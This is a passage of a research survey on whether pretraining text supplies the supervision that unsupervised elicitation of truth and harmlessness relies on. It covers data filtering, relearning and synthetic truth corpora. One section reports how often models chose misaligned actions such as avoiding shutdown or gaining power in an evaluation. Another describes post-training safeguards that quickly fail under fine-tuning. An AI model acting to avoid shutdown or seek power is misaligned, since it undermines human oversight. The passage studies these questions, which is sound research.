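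Putting deleted text back in helps to show whether leakage explains what the models learned. If 30 missed sentences were enough to teach a model about reflexives, adding about 1,000 more should teach it much more. In Yang and colleagues' smallest corpus, the addition raised accuracy from 52.8% to 53.4%, well within the noise. Leakage is therefore an unlikely explanation for what those models learned, unless almost all of the effect comes from the first few examples. Adding 10, 100 and 1,000 sentences in separate runs would check this. Influence functions could also make audits more efficient. Instead of reading 1,000 random candidates, people could read the 1,000 remaining sentences with the most influence on the test, add what they find to the filter, and repeat.

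Linguists draw opposite conclusions about what a learner needs depending on whether the model inferred the removed concept from indirect evidence or learned it from examples that leaked through the filter. Neither result is a counterexample to the claim that pretraining supplies the supervision, since indirect evidence is human writing too. Successful inference would still narrow the claim. If a model can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones after researchers have deleted every graded exercise and every correction, it did not need people's judgments of correctness, although it may well have needed their worked calculations. Filtering cannot settle whether competent writing then counts as labelling.

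### From grammar and number to truth and harmlessness

The controls also apply to truth and harmlessness with little change. Researchers can match the amount of text, restore deleted passages, read samples of what remains and train several models per corpus. Oji and colleagues' check would also work if researchers had two groups of claims, one the model could judge from the remaining text and one it could judge only from the kind of text that was deleted.

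Defining direct evidence for truth is much harder. Such evidence would be text in which someone judges whether a claim is true, and a word list can't reliably identify it. "Right" is also a direction, and "false" also appears in "false teeth" and "false alarm". Many corrections contain no such word, as when one person writes that the Titanic sank in 1911 and another replies "1912". Catching these would require understanding the exchange, so the filter would probably be a language model, and it would tend to miss the subtle judgments that a strong base model might still learn from.

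A second, independent detector would catch some of these. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes removing an object from a set of captioned pictures by deleting any picture if its caption named the object or an image model judged that the object was probably there. This catches a picture of a zebra captioned "giraffe". The image model still missed some toothbrushes, and the researchers warn that there may be other leaks they don't know about. Text has no obvious equivalent of the picture, so both detectors would have to use the same words.

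Common concepts are also harder to remove. If five countries and companies were too common to remove, verdicts about what is correct, dishonest or cruel are surely harder, since they appear in reviews, arguments, novels and school books. Deleting every document that contains one would leave a strange corpus, and the resulting model might be unable to do the task even with golden labels. Deleting only the sentence with the verdict would repeat the mistake of the narrow Persian filter, because the next sentence often makes the verdict clear. A more realistic experiment would work in stages, removing explicit verdicts first, then the exchanges around them, and then whole sources such as homework forums.

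Removing every explicit verdict from a corpus would also leave different kinds of evidence for truth and harmlessness. Correct sums reflect arithmetic as well as opinion, so truth might survive the removal because it depends partly on facts about the world. Most of the indirect evidence about harm is people's reactions to it, such as anger, apologies and grief, so harmlessness would almost certainly still depend on how people feel.

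These small models are too weak for the benchmarks on which ICM succeeded, but they could support a cheaper experiment in which an unsupervised method sorts sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. Running the method on models trained with and without the direct evidence for one grammatical rule would show whether removing that evidence lowers the method's accuracy more than it lowers accuracy on the ordinary test. The model trained on the full corpus would need to know the rule well, and Dai and colleagues' models scored above 90% on several rules.

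## Removing AI discourse or hazardous knowledge from the corpora of larger models

Safety researchers have trained much larger filtered models than the linguists did. Some wanted to know whether training a model on text about dangerous AI makes it behave worse, and others wanted to keep dangerous knowledge out of models that anyone can download. Their filters remove whole subjects from corpora of hundreds of billions of tokens. These researchers were not trying to test unsupervised elicitation, but several of the models are public, so others could use them to do so.

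### A corpus without artificial intelligence

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI. A base model that is told it is an AI has to predict what an AI would do next, and the web contains many depictions of murderous computers. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then added a midtraining stage with 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents.

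Their keyword filter deleted any document that contained certain terms, such as the names of fictional machines and AI companies. Other terms counted only in pairs, such as a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". The researchers wanted the filter to catch all 230 examples of conflict between people and machines or other non-human minds in a hand-labelled sample, while deleting less than a tenth of the corpus. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. The list was broad enough to catch harmless text too, including a podcast transcript in which the host mostly advertises a free course on professional networking.

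Tice and colleagues replaced the removed documents with random repeats from the remaining text, so the filtered model trained on about 46.5 billion repeated tokens. This kept the amount of training constant, but without a control that removed the same amount of text at random, it is unclear how much the repetition or the loss of text on other subjects contributed to the results.

Two more models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of all tokens. Other language models wrote these documents in formats such as news reports, research papers and stories. In each document, an AI faces a choice and takes either the aligned action, meaning the one its developers would want, or the misaligned one.

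Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. Misaligned actions typically help the AI avoid shutdown or gain power. Of these questions, 2,671 are based on articles and podcasts, and the synthetic documents cover the same situations. The other 1,503 are based on a textbook and have no matching documents. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. Guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the results after post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant.

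| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 |
| Unfiltered, misaligned documents added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 |
| Unfiltered, aligned documents added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| Filtered, aligned documents added | 4.2 | 4.0 | 15.6 |

The fall that people quote, from 45% to 9%, came from adding aligned documents to an unfiltered corpus. Filtering alone lowered the rate from 45% to 31%. This smaller effect is the relevant one for the question about pretraining, because filtering tests what the existing corpus taught the model, whereas adding documents shows what a corpus could teach it.

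Part of the filtering effect may come from the order of the options. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, and such a preference pulls the average over both orders towards 50%. With most prompts, the share of first choices was between 40% and 60%. Suppose a model would choose the misaligned action 31% of the time without position bias. If it instead picked the first option automatically in a fifth of its answers, it would pick that option 60% of the time overall, and its misalignment rate would be about 35%. Position bias of this size would explain roughly 4 of the 14 points. The remaining roughly 10 points are much larger than the standard errors of 1 to 2 points, but these errors only reflect differences between prompts, and only one model was trained on each corpus.

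The model trained without most of the writing about AI moved away from chance and preferred the aligned action more consistently. This is presumably because its corpus still contained a great deal of text about people who lie, cheat or cling to power. The filter removed expectations about how AIs behave but left the ordinary moral vocabulary in place.

The results after post-training support the same conclusion. When the prompt contained only the instructions for answering, filtering made a difference of 4 points. When the prompt also told the model that it was an AI assistant, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 41.0% of the time and the filtered one 31.4%. Filtering evidently matters more when the prompt contains the word "AI", so much of what it changed seems to be the model's association between that word and a way of behaving.

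### Whether order or content makes the effect last

All the models received the same post-training, yet the one with aligned documents stayed well below the others. Tice and colleagues take this as evidence that pretraining can have a lasting effect on behaviour. But the persistence may come from the order of the data as much as from its content. The model was trained on these documents throughout pretraining, before it had learned any competing behaviour, and perhaps almost anything learned that early would last.

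One check is to give the same kind of documents to a base model that has finished most of its training. Tice and colleagues did something close to this. They inserted about 500 million tokens of synthetic text either during midtraining (the last 9% of training) or in a short extra stage at the end. The models trained on such text throughout had received about 5.5 billion tokens of it. The misalignment rates below are for the article questions, and all the models were trained with unfiltered web text.

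| When the model read the documents | Aligned, base model | Aligned, after post-training | Misaligned, base model | Misaligned, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Extra stage at the end | 0.9 | 15.2 | 73.5 | 45.7 |

This reply holds up fairly well for aligned documents. A model that read them only at the end kept nearly all the benefit after post-training, with about a tenth of the text, so early exposure isn't necessary. But a model that read misaligned documents throughout ended up less misaligned after post-training than the unfiltered model, while one that read them only late ended up more misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. Order therefore matters too, but we can't tell how much from this experiment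 because the amount of text changed along with the timing.

All of this evidence concerns added documents. Nobody has moved the naturally occurring writing about AI to a different point in training, so we still don't know why the small effect of filtering persists.

The content also has to be close to the test. Tice and colleagues found that fiction with kind and reliable AI characters worked much less well than documents about the situations in the questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a similar limit in a stronger model, about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents and another on the misaligned ones, then gave both reasoning training without any safety training. On the original questions, the two copies differed in the expected direction, though by less. On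 most tests of ordinary chat, they scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a copy trained on neither set. On agentic tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that the documents may work by making alignment more salient, whatever the AI in them decides to do. If so, they would make the distinction between aligned and misaligned behavior more prominent to the model without indicating which to choose. That would be weaker supervision than supplying the answers, though an unsupervised method might still benefit from it.

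### Removing a body of knowledge

Scientific facts are more specific than expectations about a character, which are vague and which a model can piece together from many sources. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the pretraining data could keep a model from learning biology that people might misuse. Their models also had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues later used one of the unfiltered models as a baseline.

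The filter had two stages. The first selected any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which a language model had extracted from about 24,000 specialist documents. In the second, a small classifier judged whether each selected document was about the unwanted subject. A stricter version skipped the classifier and deleted every document selected in the first stage, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

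On the public multiple-choice benchmark for this knowledge, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while guessing among the four options should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that presents each option separately and compares the probabilities the model gives them. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on this version, and their general knowledge showed no clear decline.

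The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using 305 million tokens of specialist text over about 10,000 training steps. The models remained substantially resistant, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to disrupt its own internal processing of a topic. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated encyclopedia articles. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same articles did not change their scores.

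Filtered models could still use knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert alone but trivial with the right scientific abstract, and filtered models did well on them when the prompt included the abstract. The filter had therefore removed the facts but not the ability to read a passage and recognise which answer it supports.

If an unsupervised method fails to separate true from false claims about a subject removed from the pretraining data, the model may not know which claims are true. Repeating the test with the relevant passage in each prompt would give the model the facts without labeling the claims true or false. If the method then succeeds, removing the subject did not remove the model's concept of truth. Medicine or history would work as well for this test as a hazardous subject.

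O'Brien and colleagues also ask why filtering works so well here when earlier attempts to filter out toxic text gave mixed results. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a propensity, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost any text. Truth and harmlessness don't fit neatly into either category. Judging whether an action is harmful takes some knowledge, but that knowledge is spread throughout human writing, so it would probably be hard to filter out for the same reason toxicity is.

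### Removing single words

A document filter must keep or delete a whole page, even when only one paragraph contains the targeted material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They aimed to remove the model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology.

Rathi and Radford first had to decide which tokens were medical, which depends on context. "Virus" can be a medical or a computing term, and every word in "insert the catheter" is medical in context. They started from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. Language models described the features and picked out 600 that concerned medicine. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features at four or more standard deviations above the average. Its neighbours then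 also counted if they activated at least one of the features at all, and this step repeated until nothing changed.

Running this procedure on a whole corpus would take too much compute, so they used it to label a sample and trained a classifier that takes less compute to run on those labels. The classifier reads the text in both directions because the words that show which sense of "virus" is meant may come after it. In one version of the filter, called masking, the model still sees the medical tokens but is never trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, and the model isn't trained to predict that position either.

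Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the damage as a compute slowdown. Take a filtered model trained with an amount of computation $C$, and let $C_0$ be the amount with which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well. The slowdown is

$$S(C) = \frac{C}{C_0}, \qquad \text{where } L_{\text{unfiltered}}(C_0) = L_{\text{filtered}}(C)$$

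and $L$ is the loss on medical text, which is lower for better predictions. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000 and document filtering one of about 30. In other words, the largest model with medical tokens removed was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. The figure measures wasted pretraining. It does not mean that recovering the lost knowledge would take 7,000 times as much work.

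The slowdown grew with model size. To see why, suppose that both losses follow power laws, $aC^{-b}$ without the filter and $a'C^{-b'}$ with it. Setting them equal and solving for $C_0$ gives

$$S(C) = \left(\frac{a'}{a}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-b'/b}$$

The slowdown rises with computation whenever $b'$ is smaller than $b$, meaning that the filtered models improve more slowly, as Rathi and Radford observed. If the filtered models did not improve at all, $b'$ would be zero and the slowdown would grow in direct proportion to $C$. A rising slowdown therefore means that filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones as computation increases, not that larger filtered models know less medicine than smaller ones.

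The 7,000 figure also seems to involve some extrapolation. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model in the series used about 870 times as much computation as the smallest. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's computation would be smaller than any in the series, so the curve must be extended beyond the data. The trend and the large advantage over document filtering are better supported than the exact number.

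The models also scored near chance on two medical examinations, further evidence that they had lost the subject. Their scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other science subjects. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They note that GPT-2 picked up some French from the few French phrases in its English corpus. Verdicts about truth or honesty are often only a few words long, so a token filter suits them better than a document filter, but any it missed would also be harder to find.

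### Relearning cost and elicitation accuracy

Elicitation accuracy measures what a method can get out of a model as it stands. A relearning test measures how much new training on the removed material an altered model needs to match an intact one. If a concept depended on the deleted text, accuracy should fall and relearning should take more training. But the two measures can disagree, and Rathi and Radford found a clear case of this.

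They compared their filtered models to a model trained on all the medical text and then put through unlearning, which fine-tunes a finished model to disrupt its internal representations of a topic. Before any relearning, the unlearned model predicted medical text far worse than the filtered ones. But at 1.8 billion parameters, it needed 13 times fewer tokens than the model trained with token removal to match the intact model. Its loss also dropped steeply almost at once, so most of its knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

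An unsupervised method could fail on both the unlearned model and the filtered model, but for different reasons. The unlearned model still has the knowledge but the method can't reach it, whereas the filtered model never had it. Elicitation accuracy would be low in both cases, but researchers can distinguish them by measuring how much training each model needs to relearn the knowledge.

The amount of text a model needs to relearn something is also an imperfect test of whether filtering removed it. A subject such as medicine consists of thousands of facts, most of which can't be worked out from the others, so a model that has lost them needs a lot of text to relearn them. The difference between correct and incorrect is a single distinction, and a model that had never encountered it might learn it from a handful of examples, much as the small models learned to use zero from a few dozen sums.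 Slow relearning is therefore good evidence that the removed text supplied something the remaining text could not replace, but fast relearning could mean either that the concept survived or that it is simple. Teaching the same model an invented distinction of similar difficulty would help separate these two explanations, because the model can't already know it. If "correct" takes 20 examples and the invented rule takes 500, the model probably had most of the concept already.

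Relearning also brings human text back into the model. The amount of relearning needed measures how much supervision replaces the deleted material, while elicitation tests what the remaining material can do without added labels. Larger filtered models had a larger compute slowdown but needed less relearning as a share of their pretraining compute. The relearning result alone would suggest that larger models depend less on the deleted text, which is the opposite of what the slowdown alone would suggest.

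When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on synthetic documents full of false biology, the models' scores on the biology questions often went up. The models couldn't have learned true facts from false documents, so the researchers suspect that the text made them better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions. A relearning curve based on multiple-choice accuracy could rise for the same reason, before the model has relearned anything.

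### Running unsupervised elicitation on the filtered models

No published study appears to have run ICM, CCS or bootstrapping on a model pretrained without the concept in question. A first attempt would take fairly little work with the models that Tice and colleagues released, since the filtered and unfiltered versions and the questions already exist.

The questions first need rewriting because they ask a model playing an AI what it would do, and a model might choose the misaligned action even if it can identify it as misaligned. For ICM as Wen and colleagues ran it, each question would become two claims, one stating that the first action is more honest and responsible than the second and the other stating the reverse, with the same consistency rule as in Alpaca. The released answer key supplies the golden labels, but people should check a sample of it because a language model wrote the questions.

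The word "aligned" is a poor choice for the claims because the filter deleted most of the text that uses it to describe an AI. "Honest" and "responsible" remain common in the filtered corpus. A third version in which a human employee faces the same decision would also be useful. The textbook questions are the better test set if the experiment includes the models trained on synthetic documents. With 1,503 of these questions, the margin of error around 50% is at least 2.5 points.

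The wording of the options may reveal which action is aligned. In the example that Tice and colleagues print, the aligned action comes with a clause beginning "even though" that says what the AI gives up, and the misaligned one comes with a clause beginning "since" that says what it gains. If many questions follow this pattern, a search could separate the actions by their grammar. Researchers could test how well this works with an untrained network fine-tuned during the search, or with a simple classifier that sees only such words and the length of each option.

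The strict filter from *Deep Ignorance* is a reasonable stopgap control. It removed a similar share of documents on a different subject from the same web corpus, and the model trained on the filtered corpus has the same architecture. The midtraining differed, so researchers would have to repeat that stage with the mixture that Tice and colleagues used. A proper control would remove a matched share of documents at random, which requires new pretraining runs. Tice and colleagues put a complete run at about $35,000. Three runs each for the intact, filtered and randomly reduced corpora would make nine. Two of those models already exist, so the remaining seven would cost about $245,000.

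Every model should also sort items unrelated to AI, such as simple true and false statements. If the filtered model does worse on those too, the filtering damaged its general ability.

If elicitation works on the unfiltered and control models but fails on the filtered one, which still learns the task from golden labels, then the writing about AI supplied something the method needs. If elicitation works on the filtered model in the version with the human employee, the model had the moral distinction and lacked only its connection to AI. If it fails there too, deleting the text had a broader effect than expected.

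More likely, filtering would make little difference, because the corpus still contains centuries of writing about trust and betrayal. This would show that a model can judge an AI's conduct without having read much about AI. It would be little evidence about whether a model needs human judgement in general, since the filter leaves nearly all of that in the corpus. PGR could even rise if stories about treacherous machines had been competing with the moral distinction in the unfiltered model. If the ceiling fell along with the unsupervised score, the experiment would have to start again with an easier task.

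The models trained with synthetic documents allow a sharper comparison. One was trained on millions of documents in which AIs behave well, and the other on documents in which AIs behave badly in similar situations, so the two sets of documents differ little in subject or vocabulary. If a search finds the same labels in both models, the labels follow the model's concept of what is honest and responsible, regardless of how the AIs in its corpus behaved. If the labels flip, they follow the documents, which would mean that 1% of the training text was enough to determine which action the model labels as right.

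## Artificial corpora in which the statistics of truth are set by the experimenter

No filter can remove truth from natural text, because every accurate sentence is some evidence about what is true. Some researchers therefore generate the whole corpus with a program. They decide which statements are true, who makes them and which ones appear side by side, and can vary each of these independently. The resulting models are tiny and learn only a few invented facts or sums, but the researchers know exactly what was in the training data.

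In the first corpora below, no sentence calls another one false. If a model trained on them still separates true statements from false ones, it cannot have learned the difference from people's judgements of correctness.

### Speakers who are right about different things

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, start from the fact that some sources of text are more reliable than others. A health agency is usually right about vaccines and most other topics, while a conspiracy site is often wrong about both. A model could group the reliable sources into what the researchers call a truthful persona and use it to predict what such a source would write about a new topic. They hypothesize that this works only if the reliable sources have something in common.

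The experiment used invented arithmetic. Each operator had two meanings, and the researchers picked one at random to be the true one. If the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, applying the operator to 3 and 2 gave 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Every line of the corpus named a speaker and then gave an equation. Truthful speakers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful ones at most 20%. The model was a four-layer transformer.

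The main experiment had seven speakers and four operators. Speakers A, B and C used all four operators during training, but D, E, F and G used only the first three. G was truthful about all three, D about none, and E and F about some. The researchers then checked which meaning of the fourth operator the model predicted each of these four speakers would use.

In one corpus, A and B were truthful about every operator and C about none. The model predicted that G would be truthful about the fourth operator and that D would not. In the other corpus, A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. Here the model showed no clear pattern and mostly predicted that G would be untruthful about the fourth operator. It followed the precedent of the most similar of the first three speakers, who had agreed with G on two operators and was untruthful about the fourth. This was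 a sensible prediction, because truthfulness about one operator no longer went with truthfulness about the others. Both corpora contained the true answers.

Joshi and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to recover the answers from the model trained on the first corpus. The probes recovered the true answer 92–100% of the time and the false answer 79–96% of the time, regardless of who was speaking. For the answer to an unrelated operation, the figures were at most 48% and 25%. The model apparently computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the speaker. Elicitation from such a model would only need to change which answer it outputs.

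### Pairs of statements without speakers

Naming the speaker on every line makes the task easier than it would be on the web. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) leaves speakers out. Each training example is a subject and its attribute followed by another subject and its attribute, such as France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are drawn at random, so true statements tend to occur together. The "true" attribute here is the one that most often follows a subject.

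A model that has memorised the facts can predict the second attribute better if it notices whether the first was correct. After "France, Paris, Japan" the answer is certainly Tokyo, but after "France, Rome, Japan" it could be anything. With many possible attributes, noticing this reduces the average prediction loss by

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits per example. The gain is a full bit if half of the examples are true, 0.08 bits if 99% are, and 0.011 bits if 99.9% are. Ordinary training to predict text thus rewards a model for keeping track of truth.

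Training went through two phases. In the main experiment, a one-layer transformer learned 512 facts from a corpus in which 99% of the examples were true. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of 128 examples, and then predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even after a false statement. A linear probe could not separate true examples from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. The separation emerged quite abruptly, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false statements.

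The probe learned from labelled examples, so this shows that the information was in the activations, not that an unsupervised method would have found it. Encouragingly, the separation was visible in the first two principal components.

### How one layer can do this

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a simplified version of the model, where every word has its own perpendicular vector and attention weights all earlier words equally. Let $g(x)$ be the correct attribute of subject $x$, let $s(y)$ be the subject to which attribute $y$ really belongs, and let $e$ and $u$ denote the vectors that represent words as inputs and outputs. After training, the layer adds a multiple of the following to the activations once it has processed $x$ and $y$:

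$$\zeta(x,y) = \big(a\,e_{s(y)} - b\,e_x\big) + \big(c\,u_{g(x)} - d\,u_y\big)$$

All four coefficients are positive. For "France, Paris", the first two terms are multiples of the input vector for France and the last two are multiples of the output vector for Paris, so the terms in each pair largely cancel. For "France, Rome", the terms involve the vectors for France, Italy, Paris and Rome, and nothing cancels, so a false statement leaves a longer vector than a true one.

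The next step, layer normalisation, divides the activations by their length. Suppose all four coefficients are 1. At the attribute, the averaging in the attention step halves $\zeta$, so it contributes nothing to the squared length after a true statement and 1 after a false one. The vectors for the word and its position contribute 2. The squared length is therefore 2 after a true statement and 3 after a false one, so normalisation shrinks the position component from 1 to 0.71 or 0.58, respectively. A threshold between these values separates true from false. At the second subject, the same shrinking makes the scores for possible attributes more alike, which lowers the model's confidence.

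Without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true from false at the attribute, because its score would be the sum of one number for the subject and one for the attribute. The scores of "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" would then add up to the same total as those of "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", so the first two could not both lie above a threshold while the last two lay below it.

When a larger share of the statements was true, the separation between true and false took longer to appear, but it still appeared at 99.9%. At 100%, it appeared in the simplified model with fixed attention but never in the model that learned its own attention. The researchers suggest that a model of the second kind learns to attend only to the current subject, since the earlier pair is no help.

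Ravfogel and colleagues did not vary how reliably true statements occur together, but the formula extends easily to that case. The gain is the information that the truth of one statement gives about the truth of the next. If half of the statements are true and neighbouring statements match 90% of the time, the gain is 0.53 bits. At 75% it is 0.19 bits, and at 50%, where neighbours are unrelated, it is zero. Tracking truth across statements would then bring no gain, although a model could still memorise every fact.

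### The same facts, grouped and shuffled

To see what this means for unsupervised elicitation, imagine two corpora of short documents that each name the capitals of France, Japan, Spain and Kenya. Both contain the same statements. For each country, half of the statements name the true capital (Paris, Tokyo, Madrid, Nairobi) and half name a single wrong city (Lyon, Osaka, Seville, Mombasa). In the grouped corpus, each document has one speaker, who is either right about all four countries or wrong about all four. In the shuffled corpus, a program has redistributed the statements among the documents at random.

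The table gives the coherence, in bits, of three sets of answers for models that have learned these corpora perfectly. The last two columns give the results of the same calculation when three quarters of the statements are true.

| Answers | Grouped, half true | Shuffled, half true | Grouped, three quarters true | Shuffled, three quarters true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four true | −1 | −4 | −0.4 | −1.7 |
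| All four false | −1 | −4 | −2 | −8 |
| France false, the rest true | impossible | −4 | impossible | −3.2 |

When half of the statements are true, all sixteen sets of answers tie in the shuffled corpus, so an unsupervised method can find nothing. In the grouped corpus, only two sets remain possible. A search would show which answers belong together, but choosing which group is true would be a guess, much as it is with CCS. The search would be missing one bit of information however many questions there are, whereas in the shuffled corpus it would be missing one bit per question.

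When three quarters of the statements are true, the true answers are the most coherent ones in both corpora. In the shuffled corpus this requires no concept of truth, because the model only has to give the more common answer to each question. ICM's mutual predictability score would favour the true answers only in the model trained on the shuffled corpus, which has no concept of truth. There the true set scores 6.3 bits higher than the false set. In the grouped corpus both sets score 0, because every answer follows with certainty from the others.

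High accuracy on questions answered in the corpus is therefore poor evidence that a model represents truth. A better test is a question whose most common answer in the corpus is wrong. Suppose unreliable speakers mention Australia more often than reliable ones, so that three quarters of the statements about its capital name Sydney. When the prompt contains several true answers about other countries, a model trained on grouped documents should predict Canberra, while one trained on shuffled documents should predict Sydney.

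It also matters whether the errors are random or repeated. If unreliable speakers chose at random among nine wrong cities per country, the true set would beat any particular false set by 12.7 bits in either corpus, even if only half of the statements were true. Ravfogel and colleagues used such random errors. A popular misconception is closer to the version with one recurring wrong answer.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured this difference. The main corpora had no speakers and contained one correct and one incorrect solution to each mathematical problem. A model that copied these frequencies would assign the correct solution 50% of the total probability of the correct solution and all possible errors. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters assigned it 59%, and models of 0.4 to 3 billion parameters, trained on a larger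 corpus, assigned it about 55–57%. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share stayed close to 50% at the same sizes. The correct solution did receive more than half against a different kind of false rule, which altered only the first multiplication, but Krestnikov could not establish why. Training to predict text can therefore slightly favour correct solutions over scattered errors, but mostly not over a consistent false system.

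### What reinforcement learning amplified

Elicitation takes place after pretraining, and the closest controlled experiments on that stage use reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model for correct answers gives it more help than unsupervised elicitation does, so if something is still impossible with that help, an unsupervised method is unlikely to achieve it.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained models from scratch on mathematical documents and up to three collections of solved problems. Two collections gave their solutions as code in different styles, and the third used ordinary language, so the format of an answer showed which part of the corpus the model was drawing on. Language models had written these solutions, so the experimenters controlled only the mixture, unlike in the toy corpora. After pretraining, the models mixed the formats. Reinforcement learning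 on GSM8K questions then made each model converge on one format, usually within the first pass through the questions, which was also when accuracy rose most.

The winning format was usually the most accurate one, but not always. In one case, a model started with 62% of its answers in one code style and 28% in a more accurate one, and training amplified the more accurate style. After the researchers doubled the amount of the first style in the corpus, the answers started out in similar proportions, but training amplified the first style and the model ended up worse. The winning format also depended on model size. From the same corpus, models with 150 million parameters converged on code and models with a billion on ordinary language, even though the larger model had started out using ordinary language least.

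In the main run, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly by the end, so training made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. On a harder set of problems, the three one-billion-parameter models whose corpus included the ordinary-language collection improved by about 10 points. The two without it gained 4 to 5 points, from much lower starting scores. On recent competition problems, the models barely improved in single attempts but solved more problems at least once in 64.

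Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, looked more directly for abilities that reinforcement learning could create, and found that it can build new ones from existing skills. They generated all the training text, arithmetic word problems with a known number of steps, and pretrained models of 100 million parameters on problems with 2 to 10 steps. For problems in this range, reinforcement learning raised accuracy in single attempts but not the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the model could occasionally solve, raised that share too, including on problems with 15 to 20 steps that the model could almost never solve before.

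Reinforcement learning could not supply the skills themselves. In another experiment, the pretraining corpus contained long problems in one setting, such as a zoo, but only two-step problems in another, such as a school. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the corpus, later reinforcement learning on both settings failed to transfer the longer reasoning to school problems. At 1%, it succeeded, even for problems with 20 steps.

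In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found that small models that could reliably perform every step of a task might still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training, because there was nothing to reward. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining the steps solved this.

These results support the idea that post-training mostly draws on what the corpus supplied, but they make it less clear what counts as supplied. Zhang and colleagues' model had been trained on every component of a 15-step solution, but never on a complete one. The equivalent for truth would be a model that can check each step of a proof but has never judged a whole proof. An unsupervised method might combine these checks into a correct verdict, though nobody seems to have tried this on a controlled corpus.

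### From artificial corpora to web text

Ravfogel and colleagues show that co-occurrence is enough to produce a representation of truth under simple conditions. There is less evidence that large models acquired theirs this way.

False statements would first have to cluster in natural text. The researchers examined 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were labelled "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance predicts. But such labels normally record what an article presents as fact. An event can be "certain-false" in a true sentence, such as "the bomb did not explode", so the figures may reflect clusters of negations rather than errors. Even if the labels did mark errors, one event's label would give only about 0.0003 bits of information about another's, roughly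 a fortieth of the gain in the weakest setting where the toy model still learned to separate true from false. Long documents offer many such clues, and the wider web surely varies more in reliability than news does, but nobody has measured by how much.

Ravfogel and colleagues then replaced the invented facts with English sentences. They trained small transformers with 2 to 9 layers on pairs of factual statements, again placing true ones next to true ones. The two phases reappeared, and by the end of training a probe could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Each model saw only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment could not show whether a general notion of truth would emerge.

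In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the correct ending of a statement was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the activations along the direction from false to true raised the probability again. These results fit the theory, but the first has a simpler explanation. Language models pick up patterns from their prompts, so two false sentences may lead the model to expect another.

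Ravfogel and colleagues also tested saved versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. Between steps 3,000 and 80,000, the share of facts it completed correctly rose from 24% to 82%. Over the same period, a probe's score for classifying the preceding statements as true or false rose from 0.59 to 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing. The two measures rose together for most of this time, so the phases were much less distinct than in the toy model. The researchers found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. Large models therefore probably don't use the toy model's mechanism, even if co-occurrence drives them to track truth.

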